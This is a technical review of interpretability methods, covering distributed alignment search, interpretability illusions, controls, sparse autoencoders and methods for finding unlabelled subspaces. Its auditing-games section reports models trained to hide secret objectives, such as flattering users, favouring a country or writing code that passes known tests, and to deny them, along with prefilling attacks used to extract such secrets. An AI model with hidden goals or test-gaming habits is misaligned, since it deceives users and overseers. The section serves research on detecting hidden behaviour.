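In Gemma, restricting the mask to the region centres hardly changed the city scores (86 for the continent, 64 for the language and 59 for the country), but it lowered the MCQA score from 80 to 39. This suggests that the region carries enough information about a city's attributes, while the answer position depends on differences within regions.

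The paper also replaced the mixture with a single factor analyzer, which has one centre and one set of directions for all vectors. The single analyzer matched the MFA on the city attributes, so dividing the vectors into regions gave no advantage there. On MCQA it scored about 35% in both models, close to the 33% for a swap that does nothing. The paper takes this as evidence that more complex tasks need local geometry.

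The single factor analyzer may fail simply because it has too few directions, not because it uses the same ones for all vectors. PCA also uses one set of directions for all vectors, yet it reaches 77.9% on MCQA in Gemma, close to the MFA, and beats the MFA in Llama. The factor analyzer had at most 50 directions for this task, while PCA keeps as many components as the data allow.

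## Controls for supervision and expressive power

DAS searches for any subspace whose swap makes the model give the expected answer. The model may use that subspace to represent the variable, or it may not use the subspace at all, even though swapping it produces the right answer. Both cases can produce the same IIA, so researchers need other tests to distinguish them. The risk of finding an unused subspace grows with the supervision a method receives and the number of parameters it can fit.

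### What each method receives

The counts in the table are for hidden vectors of 4,096 numbers and include only the values that a method fits with supervision. "RAVEL" refers to the procedure of Huang and colleagues, and "MIB" refers to that of Mueller and colleagues.

| Method | Labels | Counterfactual pairs | Values fitted with supervision | Data for selecting coordinates | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
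| Full vector | None | None | 0 | None | Layer, token |
| Linear probe | Target attribute | None | 4,096 per value of the attribute | Labels | Layer, token, weight penalty |
| Supervised dictionary | Every known attribute | None | One vector per value | Labels | Choice of attributes |
| PCA or SAE, RAVEL | Target attribute | For tuning only | One classifier weight per coordinate and value | Labels | Layer, sparsity penalty |
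| PCA or SAE, MIB | To work out expected answers | Yes | One gate per coordinate | Pairs | Layer, token |
| DBM on neurons | To work out expected answers | Yes | 4,096 | Pairs | Layer, token, sparsity penalty (RAVEL) |
| DAS | To work out expected answers | Yes | 4,096 × *k* | Pairs | Layer, token, *k* |
| MDAS | The same, for all attributes | Yes, including pairs where the answer should stay | 4,096 × *k* | Pairs | Layer, token, *k* |
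| DAS with a non-linear function | To work out expected answers | Yes | 4,096 × *k*, plus any extra layers | Pairs | As for DAS, plus the choice of function |

An SAE with 16,384 latents also has about 134 million weights. These are learned from unlabelled activations, so they can't be fitted to the answers the researcher hopes to see, whereas DAS fits all its parameters to produce those answers.

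### How an unused direction can change the answer

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a way for a swap to succeed without touching the route that normally carries the variable. It combines two directions:

- A disconnected direction has different values on the two prompts, but nothing later in the model reads it.
- A dormant direction could change the output, but it has nearly the same value on every prompt.

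Swapping either direction alone does nothing. To show what happens when a swap combines them, Makelov and colleagues use a network that copies its input *x* to its output *y* through three neurons:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The first neuron is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the input. Suppose the base input is 1 and the counterfactual input is 5, and we swap the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two neurons:

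1. The hidden vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), so their difference is (4, 0, 4).
2. The part of this difference along the chosen direction is (2, 2, 0). All of it comes from the first neuron, because the second is 0 on both inputs.
3. Adding it to the base vector gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for the counterfactual input.

The third neuron still has its base value. The swap has activated a neuron that is otherwise always 0, using a difference in a neuron that has no downstream effect. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

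Swapping the third neuron alone also gives 5, and the two swaps produce the same output for every pair of inputs. The DAS loss is therefore the same for both, and testing on new pairs can't distinguish them. If the chosen direction makes an angle α with the disconnected direction, the effect is proportional to cos α sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees. Training for a stronger effect therefore pushes the direction towards an equal mixture.

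### The same effect in GPT-2 small

An MLP layer has many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP computes 3,072 activations and projects them down to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space have no effect on the MLP's output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for where the model represents the order of the names in the indirect object task. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write this information, and the name mover heads in later layers read it. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, but earlier work found that it contributes little to the task. Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to find one direction in this MLP's activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The two prompts in each test pair differed only in the order of the names, so a successful swap makes the model answer with the subject instead of the indirect object.

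They then split each direction into a part that affects later computation and a part that doesn't, and swapped activations along each part separately. For the MLP, the output weights determine the two parts exactly. In the residual stream, every direction can affect at least one later component, so they approximated the split using the directions that the name mover heads read from.

| What they swapped | Fall in the logit difference | Share of answers that changed to the subject |
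|---|---|---|
| All MLP activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its readable part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its ignored part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its readable part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its ignored part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

A fall of 100% means that on average the model no longer prefers the indirect object. The residual direction works nearly as well without its ignored part, so it passes the test. The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its own ignored part. Swapping all the MLP's activations even makes the model slightly more confident in its original answer.

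Ordinary overfitting doesn't explain this result, because the test prompts had new names, objects and places and a new template. Overfitting did occur when Makelov and colleagues trained DAS on prompts with only two names. Using more dimensions doesn't remove the problem. Swapping a 100-dimensional subspace in the MLP changed 13% of the answers, but when they separated the readable and ignored parts of those dimensions and swapped all the parts, only 2% changed.

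Makelov and colleagues also tested an MLP with random weights. To keep the rest of the model working, they left the real MLP in place and added to its output only the change that a swap caused in the random one. DAS found a direction in the random MLP with a larger effect than the one it found in the real MLP. A random layer has learned nothing about names, so the effect depends mainly on the layer's position between the heads that write the information and the heads that read it. They therefore expect similar directions in most MLP layers that lie between two communicating components.

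They recommend using DAS in a bottleneck such as the residual stream. RAVEL and most of MIB do so, which makes their DAS scores less vulnerable to this problem. The problem can still occur, since some directions in the residual stream may not affect the heads that matter for a task.

### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) get about the same results as Makelov et al.: an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The two groups disagree about what these results mean.

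Wu and colleagues argue that the test can reject a genuine representation. In the copying network, the third neuron, (0, 0, 1), carries the input. Its readable part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using only this part in the swap formula gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so by this calculation the genuine direction loses 80% of its effect. They do not find this loss suspicious, because hidden vectors naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore.

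The result depends on whether the readable part is rescaled to length 1, as the swap formula requires. Makelov and colleagues in effect do this by swapping the subspace that the readable part spans. With rescaling, the swap gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the genuine direction passes. (Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling makes the loss larger, but here it removes the loss.) The illusory direction also passes, because this network's output depends on only one direction, (0, 2, 1), and the readable part of either direction lies along it. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect and the genuine one keeps 20%, so neither version of the test identifies the genuine direction in this network. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output depends on 768 dimensions.

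Another objection is that the illusion depends on the choice of axes, since rotating the three neurons gives an equivalent network in which the supposedly illusory direction carries the input. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this for the toy network. They reply that in a real model, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream, and these components seem to have different functions. They also accept that the MLP might contain two real representations of name order whose effects cancel, but think it unlikely that this happens in every such layer.

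Wu and colleagues also regard an IIA of 4% as a failed search, since DAS reached about 85% in their study of Alpaca. Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit difference because several components usually contribute to one signal, and three components with an effect of this size could together change the answer. But a large percentage drop in the logit difference can correspond to a tiny change in probability. If a model chooses between two names and its probability for the indirect object falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50% but the answer stays the same.

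In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues studied facts in GPT-2 XL, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. They trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, and swapping activations along many of these directions changed the model's answer. Wu and colleagues object that testing a direction on the pair it was trained on shows only that the swap can produce the other prompt's answer. They would train on many facts and test on new ones.

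Researchers still disagree about whether a normally inactive route is part of the model's causal structure or something the intervention creates. For the MLP in layer 8, the experiment with random weights favours the second view. But nobody relying on IIA would have claimed to find name order there, so the problem is more serious for scores that measure effect size, such as CausalGym's log odds-ratio, than for IIA.

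### Adding non-linear functions to DAS

The two non-linear versions of DAS in the 2025 BlackboxNLP shared task came from the only team to enter its causal variable track. One passes the features through a tanh function, which squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The other adds a small MLP before the tanh. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* gives these scores for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses:

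| Variable | DAS | DAS with tanh | DAS with MLP and tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| Country | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Language | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Answer position | 77 (91) | – | 81 (94) |
| Answer token | 94 (100) | – | 95 (100) |
| Carry | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | – |

The country shows the largest gain, from 8 points above the 50% for doing nothing to 20.

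Two results are evidence against the idea that the extra flexibility simply let the method produce whatever answers it was trained to give. The tanh version does as well on cities as the MLP version, which can fit far more complicated functions. The tanh version also gains nothing on the carry, so it doesn't raise every score. The MLP version would have been a stricter test on the carry, but the team didn't enter it there.

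According to the *Findings*, the added MLP is used only during training. If so, the gain may come from learning a better rotation rather than from a more flexible swap. The organizers still ask for more controls, because a featurizer can itself learn to compute the variable.

### Maps that fit untrained models

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under certain conditions, for any algorithm with the same outputs as the network, some invertible map gives perfect IIA. The main condition is that different inputs always produce different hidden vectors. The map can then recover the input from the hidden vector, compute the variable, and put it in the coordinates to be swapped. After the swap, the inverse map turns the result into a hidden vector that leads to the expected answer. The theorem doesn't show that training can find such a map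 or that the map would work on new inputs.

Their experiments address those questions by measuring IIA on separate test data. They compare sets of neurons, rotations as in DAS, and reversible neural networks, which can represent complicated non-linear maps and still have an exact inverse.

The first experiment used a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ. IIA for the variables that record whether each pair matches dropped substantially in the third layer with a rotation, but was nearly perfect in every layer with the reversible network. Results from the more flexible map therefore don't show where these variables are easy to find. The most complex maps also reached over 80% IIA on a network with random weights.

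An algorithm that just copies the first object before computing the answer stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their reversible network wasn't powerful enough in this case, since the first object seems to be recoverable from the hidden vectors.

A further experiment used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and a version of the indirect object task, with the order of the names as the variable. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learn this task, but the reversible networks reached perfect IIA on untrained models of every size. The trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters had lower scores than their untrained versions.

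The largest model started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer reversible network gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. Reversible networks with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later, and rotations came close only on the fully trained model.

These results support the restriction to rotations in ordinary DAS. A rotation may miss a variable that the model encodes non-linearly, but the rotation's score rises as the model learns the task. Restricting the map doesn't remove the need for controls, since DAS also had some effect on an untrained model in CausalGym. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex the map should be allowed to be, a problem researchers also faced with probes.

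### Selecting from a random dictionary

Unsupervised dictionaries need a similar control, because the selection step uses supervision. Suppose a dictionary has 32,768 random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and each latent reads and writes along its own direction. A typical direction's cosine with the continent direction is only about 1/64 in magnitude, but some directions have larger positive or negative cosines.

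Swapping the 550 latents with the largest absolute cosines transfers roughly the whole difference between Tokyo and Paris along the continent direction. Along a typical other direction, the swap transfers only about 13% of the difference, plus random noise. The dictionary contains no information about continents, so selection alone has created a usable feature. A random rotation has only 4,096 directions to choose from, and its best 550 transfer about half of the continent difference.

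The example exaggerates what selection can do with a real SAE, where most latents are inactive on any given prompt. But it shows why the control dictionary should be as large as the trained one. Researchers can run the same supervised mask over both dictionaries and attribute only the difference in scores to the trained directions.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares trained SAEs with three baselines that fix either the dictionary directions or the activation patterns at random. The baselines match trained SAEs on causal editing, so training the dictionary brought no measurable benefit on that test, though the test may be too easy to reveal a difference.

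### A protocol for comparing methods

A fair comparison between DAS and an unsupervised dictionary could use the following procedure:

1. **Use the same selection data.** Give every method the same pairs for learning a subspace or mask. Choose layers, token positions and other settings on a second set of pairs, try equally many settings for each method, and report scores on a third set. MIB's common mask already equalizes the selection step for neurons, principal components and SAE latents.

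2. **Match the dimensions.** Compare methods at several feature sizes, and include a random subspace of each size. For an SAE, count the dimensions that the chosen latents span, since a few thousand latents can span the whole hidden vector. This still leaves DAS with more values to fit than a mask, so repeat the comparison with fewer training pairs to see which method depends more on having many examples.

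3. **Hold out entities and templates together.** RAVEL holds out one or the other. A test with new cities in new sentences prevents a method from relying on familiar examples of either.

4. **Shuffle the labels.** Assign each city a random continent, keep it the same in every prompt, and train the method to produce these false answers. A high score for familiar cities in new templates means that the method can memorize cities. Scores for new cities should stay at chance, because nothing about a new city reveals its false continent. Control tasks for probes work in the same way.

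5. **Repeat the search on an untrained model.** Use the same architecture, pairs and training budget. Keep the pairs that the model answers wrongly, because removing them, as MIB does, would leave almost nothing to test. If the untrained model gives a similar IIA, the score is no evidence that the trained model computes the variable. For a single component, a version with random weights can serve the same purpose, as in the MLP experiment.

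6. **Replace the dictionary with a random one.** Keep its size and typical number of active latents the same, and learn a new mask. Reusing the old mask would test only whether those particular latents matter.

7. **Check the activations after the swap.** Compare them with activations from ordinary prompts that have the new value, especially along directions that later components read. In GPT-2 small, the MLP's output normally differs only slightly between the two name orders along the direction that guides the name movers. After the illusory swap, it differed strongly and in the opposite direction. In an MLP, also repeat the swap without the part that the output weights ignore.

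The last check needs care because even a genuine swap can create an unusual combination. Swapping the third neuron of the copying network gives (1, 0, 5), although the first and third neurons are equal on every real input. Each value is normal by itself, whereas the illusory swap sets the second neuron to 2 when it should always be 0. Methods can score well on RAVEL by producing impossible combinations, such as Paris being in Japan but still in Europe, so rejecting every unfamiliar combination would also reject the separation that the benchmark is meant to measure.

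## When the variable is not known in advance

RAVEL and MIB supply each method with the variable to look for, its values, and suitable prompts. A researcher who wants to know why a model makes a strange mistake, or whether it has a hidden aim, starts without any of this.

### What supervised localization takes for granted

DAS needs a named variable, its value on each prompt, and pairs of prompts that separate it from other variables. If the variable is a city's continent, the researcher can look up the values in an atlas and generate the pairs from a template. Huang and Hahn (2025) point out in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* that these requirements mean the researcher has to anticipate how the model might work.

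We also learn little from a failed search, like the one for the carry in Gemma. The variable may be absent, outside the places searched, or encoded in a way that the method can't express.

For example, suppose two coordinates *a* and *b* are each 1 or −1, and the variable is whether they are equal. Later layers compute this by multiplying them. Swapping *b* alone gives the right value for only half of all pairs, the same as making no swap. Swapping both coordinates always works, but it also transfers *a* and *b*, which the model may use for something else. A linear method would therefore get a low Cause score or a low Iso score, even though the vector determines the variable exactly. A non-linear map could give the product its own coordinate, but sufficiently flexible maps also succeed on untrained models, so it is hard to show that a variable is absent.

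### The case for dictionaries as discovery tools

Training an SAE doesn't require choosing a variable in advance, and it produces a list of candidates. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this is what SAEs are good for. In the concept detection and steering tests where SAEs lost to simple baselines, the researcher supplies the concept, whereas in discovery the researcher is trying to find it. The concept may still be familiar. For example, a researcher who knows what surprise is may not know beforehand that it predicts clicks on headlines.

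They rely mainly on two examples. In the first, Movva and others trained an SAE on numerical representations of texts such as news headlines. They selected the latents that best predicted an outcome, such as reader engagement, and had a language model describe them. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or prompting a language model did, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

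In the second, Lindsey and others used a method closely related to SAEs to study how a model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". As soon as the model wrote the first line, latents for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were active. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme before starting the second line, and interventions confirmed it.

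The headline example concerns patterns in text, so it doesn't matter whether any language model uses the concepts. The couplet example is closer to localization. There, the researchers used the latents to form a hypothesis, which they then had to test by intervening.

Peng and colleagues also explain why an unreliable latent does less harm in discovery. Once a latent has suggested a concept, researchers can label the data for that concept directly and stop using the latent. A detector or a steering method has no such second stage. The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is a sorting of published successes and failures, which also differ in their data and baselines. (Peng and colleagues don't rule out that SAEs will prove useful for known concepts too.)

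### Latents with misleading labels or no causal role

A latent's description usually comes from the texts that activate it, so the description may be wrong about how the latent affects the model, and the latent may have no effect at all. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs with random components were nearly as interpretable as trained ones, so a clear description is weak evidence that the model uses the concept.

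Peng and colleagues reply that researchers can check each candidate. This is enough for headlines, where the hypothesis is only that a concept predicts engagement. One of their examples for a model's computation is checking whether an addition latent is active during addition, but this doesn't establish that the model uses the latent to add. Checking candidates also can't recover a variable that has no latent in the dictionary.

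Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether reading activations helps to identify causes. One of their cases is a mistake by Gemma-3-27B about this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`randomNum(10, 2)` returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, for example by giving it as 2 to 9. When the parameters were named `a` and `b` instead, it did so in only 1 of 30. Gemma seems to treat the two arguments as the limits of the range because of the original parameter names.

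Karvonen and colleagues collected many such cases automatically. They gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some runs Opus could also look up the most active SAE latents at chosen tokens, with their descriptions, or use one of two other tools that describe activations in words. None of the tools improved its predictions for either target model. Replacing Opus with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro gave similar results.

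The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. Karvonen and colleagues examined edits that did change the behaviour and found that one of the other tools, which describes activations in free text, stated the causal link for 0.6% of them. A list of active latents has no obvious way to express such a link.

Opus could only read activations, because intervening would have nearly revealed the answer. The result leaves open whether latents help in choosing which interventions to try. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive.

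### Auditing games

An auditing game tests discovery more directly. One group trains a model to have a secret goal or habit, and investigators who don't know the secret try to find it. In a game by Marks and others (2025), three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was related to exploiting its reward. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) lists behavioural probes, data analysis and SAE tools as the methods used in such audits. Four teams are too few to measure what the SAEs contributed, and people can't play again once they know the answer.

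Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that played the same game with chat, interpretability tools and a search through the training data. It won 13% of the time. The rate rose to 42% when many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings. Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the search were key to winning. However, it had also used this game to develop the agent, so the results may not carry over to other models.

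Other games compare SAEs with simpler methods. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep three kinds of secret: a word that the model hints at, an encoded instruction that it follows, and the user's gender. A smaller language model then had to guess the secret from one exchange with the trained model, sometimes with added information from an SAE or from the logit lens, which converts a hidden vector in a middle layer directly into likely next words.

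An earlier study of the same word game, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), shows how an SAE could help. A latent corresponding to "smile" was strongly active while the model gave hints for that word without writing it. Cywiński and colleagues found that both SAEs and the logit lens usually improved the guesses. The same kind of information from the model before it was trained on the secret mostly didn't help, so the improvement came from the secret.

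But simpler methods worked better when the investigator asked for the secret directly. One is prefilling, where the investigator writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is", and lets the model continue. Another is to have the model write the user's side of the conversation. Both revealed the instruction and the gender over 90% of the time but were much less effective for the secret word. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, which leaves little to find with an SAE.

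Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison, *AuditBench*. They gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to admit to them. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and in most conditions had one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and succeeded if at least one was correct. In three conditions, a second language model wrote many varied inputs for the tool.

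| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with generated inputs | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with generated inputs | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated inputs | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Without the generated inputs, the first three tools did no better than chat. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

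SAEs did help in individual cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and Haiku discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts when it could only chat with the model and in 8 of 16 when it also had an SAE. Latents about AI governance led Haiku to ask about specific policies. But Haiku succeeded in 14 attempts using activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, and in 15 using prefilling with generated inputs.

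In another case, the model's hidden behaviour was to write code that gives the expected answers to known tests without solving the problem. The SAE showed a relevant clue, a latent for the format of competitive programming problems, but Haiku asked general questions about puzzles and coding and did not form the right hypothesis.

Interpretability tools seem more useful here when the model learned its behaviour from documents describing it. On such models with the weaker training against confessing, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that learned from example conversations, they made almost no difference, and were slightly harmful when the training against confessing was stronger. Sheshadri and colleagues took the idea of training on documents from Marks and others, and this kind of training may partly explain why Anthropic found interpretability tools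 so valuable in that game.

Implanted secrets can also be unrealistically easy to find. In an early version of their experiment, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of their three kinds of model without unrelated conversations. The models' activations became biased towards the secret, and the interpretability tools looked much better than in the later version.

SAEs do better than language models alone at describing how several models differ. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), more of the differences found with SAEs held up, although the two methods did about equally well when comparing only two models. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) also compares an SAE pipeline with a simpler LLM-based one, and finds the simpler one competitive.

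### Finding subspaces without labels

A dictionary lists values, such as individual names or countries, and the researcher has to recognize which values belong to the same variable. Huang and Hahn try to find the variables directly with neighbor distance minimization (NDM), which divides the whole space of hidden vectors into perpendicular subspaces without labels or a causal model.

The idea is that a variable has only one value at a time. A subspace that contains just one variable should therefore hold the same few values again and again, while a subspace that mixes variables holds many combinations. In the toy network, whose neurons hold *c* + *l* and *c* − *l*, suppose that *c* is 2 or 6, *l* is 1 or 3, and all four combinations occur:

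| *c* and *l* | The two neurons | Continent and language directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 3 and 1 | 2.8 and 1.4 |
| 2 and 3 | 5 and −1 | 2.8 and 4.2 |
| 6 and 1 | 7 and 5 | 8.5 and 1.4 |
| 6 and 3 | 9 and 3 | 8.5 and 4.2 |

In each neuron, every value is 2 away from its nearest neighbour. Along the continent and language directions, every value occurs twice, so the distance to the nearest neighbour is zero. We can find the right rotation by making these distances small, without knowing what *c* and *l* mean.

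For *N* hidden vectors, NDM learns a rotation *R* that minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{s} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathrm{dist}\left( (Rh_n)^{(s)},\; (Rh_{n^*})^{(s)} \right),$$

where $(Rh_n)^{(s)}$ is the part of the rotated vector in subspace *s*, and $n^*$ is the nearest other vector within that subspace. Training starts with small subspaces of equal size. It regularly estimates how much information each pair of subspaces shares, merges pairs that share too much, and stops when no such pair remains.

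Because NDM favors independent subspaces, it may put related variables together. If the toy data contained only Paris and Tokyo, NDM would mix continent and language, as PCA does. It might also keep a city's country and continent in one subspace, whereas RAVEL rewards separating them.

Huang and Hahn tested NDM on GPT-2 small, using five pieces of information that earlier work had located, such as the previous token and the subject's name. They swapped one subspace at a time and measured how unevenly the effect was distributed with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all subspaces have equal effects and close to 1 if a single subspace has nearly all of it. They consider a score above 0.6 satisfactory. Since larger subspaces tend to have larger effects, they also divided each effect by the subspace's number of dimensions or by its variance. Averaging each measure over the five tests gives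 these scores:

| How the method forms subspaces | Effect | Effect per dimension | Effect per unit of variance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rotation | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Principal components, better of two versions | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Clusters of SAE latents | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| NDM | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

NDM has the best average, but before the adjustments for size its average hardly differs from that of clusters of SAE latents. NDM also had an advantage because Huang and Hahn report the settings that worked best on these tests. Someone looking for unknown variables couldn't choose settings this way.

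The score measures how concentrated information is in a subspace, not whether it is isolated there, so a subspace that carries the previous token may also carry other information. The score isn't comparable with IIA, and Huang and Hahn didn't include DAS.

Huang and Hahn also ran NDM on Qwen2.5-1.5B with prompts that contradict what the model knows, for example by stating that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. The model can then answer "Literature" from the prompt or "Physics" from memory. Swapping one 256-dimensional subspace interfered only with answers from memory, and swapping a 64-dimensional one interfered only with answers from the prompt. Nobody had labelled these subspaces in advance, although they designed the prompts to separate the two sources. NDM's subspaces have at least 32 dimensions, so it may miss variables that occupy fewer.

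### From a latent to a tested variable

Discovery methods can suggest a variable, which supervised localization can then test. Gemma's mistake about `randomNum` is a convenient example because the effect of renaming the parameters is already known. The latents and swaps below are hypothetical.

1. **Propose a variable.** Compare the latents that are active when Gemma gives the wrong range with those active when it gives the right one. Suppose a latent described as "upper and lower limits" is active only in the first case. The proposed variable is whether Gemma treats the arguments as limits. The causal model then predicts an upper end of 9 for `randomNum(10, 2)` if it does, and 11 if it doesn't.

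2. **Write counterfactual pairs.** Let the base prompt use the names `max` and `min` with the arguments 10 and 2. Let the counterfactual use `a` and `b` with 20 and 5, for which the correct upper end is 24. Different numbers make it possible to tell what a swap has transferred:

| What the swap transfers | Upper end that Gemma should give |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 |
| Only whether the arguments are limits | 11 |
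| Only the arguments | 19 |
| The finished answer | 24 |

3. **Fit a subspace.** Train DAS at several layers and tokens to produce 11. Include prompts that ask for the name of the first parameter, where the answer should still be `max` after the swap. Train in the other direction too, so that a swap can also cause the mistake.

4. **Test it on held-out cases.** Use new numbers, new functions and new names. Karvonen and colleagues found that `upper` and `lower` also cause the mistake, while `multiplier` and `offset` suppress it. If the subspace works for `max` and `min` but not for `upper` and `lower`, it probably encodes particular names and not how Gemma interprets the arguments. The controls for DAS, such as an untrained model, apply here as well.

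Every step can introduce errors. The dictionary may have no latent for the variable, or the description may point to the wrong one. For example, a latent for JavaScript functions could be active in the same conversations but have nothing to do with the mistake.

Renaming `max` to `a` changes the interpretation, but it also replaces a common word with a single letter. If all the training pairs do this, DAS may find a subspace for short parameter names rather than the interpretation. Training pairs with `multiplier` and `offset` would help, but the researcher would then need other names for the final test.

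If DAS fails, the researcher faces the ambiguity described earlier, although the renaming experiment still shows that something relevant differs between the prompts. If DAS succeeds, the researcher has to account for how many variables they tried. Someone who tries fifty and reports the best needs to test it on a final set of prompts that weren't used to choose it.

RAVEL and MIB supply the variables in advance, so they test only the later steps. Both use labels or interventions to pick out the relevant latents, so a dictionary's score does not rise if anyone would recognize one of its latents as "Asia", or fall if its continent latents have misleading descriptions. A single accurate latent for Asia could give a researcher the idea of a continent variable, even if the dictionary lacks latents for other continents and scores badly.

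Auditing games include the first step, but their results also depend on how well the investigator uses the clues. They can also leave wrong guesses unpenalized. In *AuditBench*, an investigator who makes nine wrong guesses and one right guess does as well as an investigator whose guesses are all right. A test of discovery would have to count the wrong guesses too, because a researcher has to build a set of counterfactual pairs and search the model for each one.
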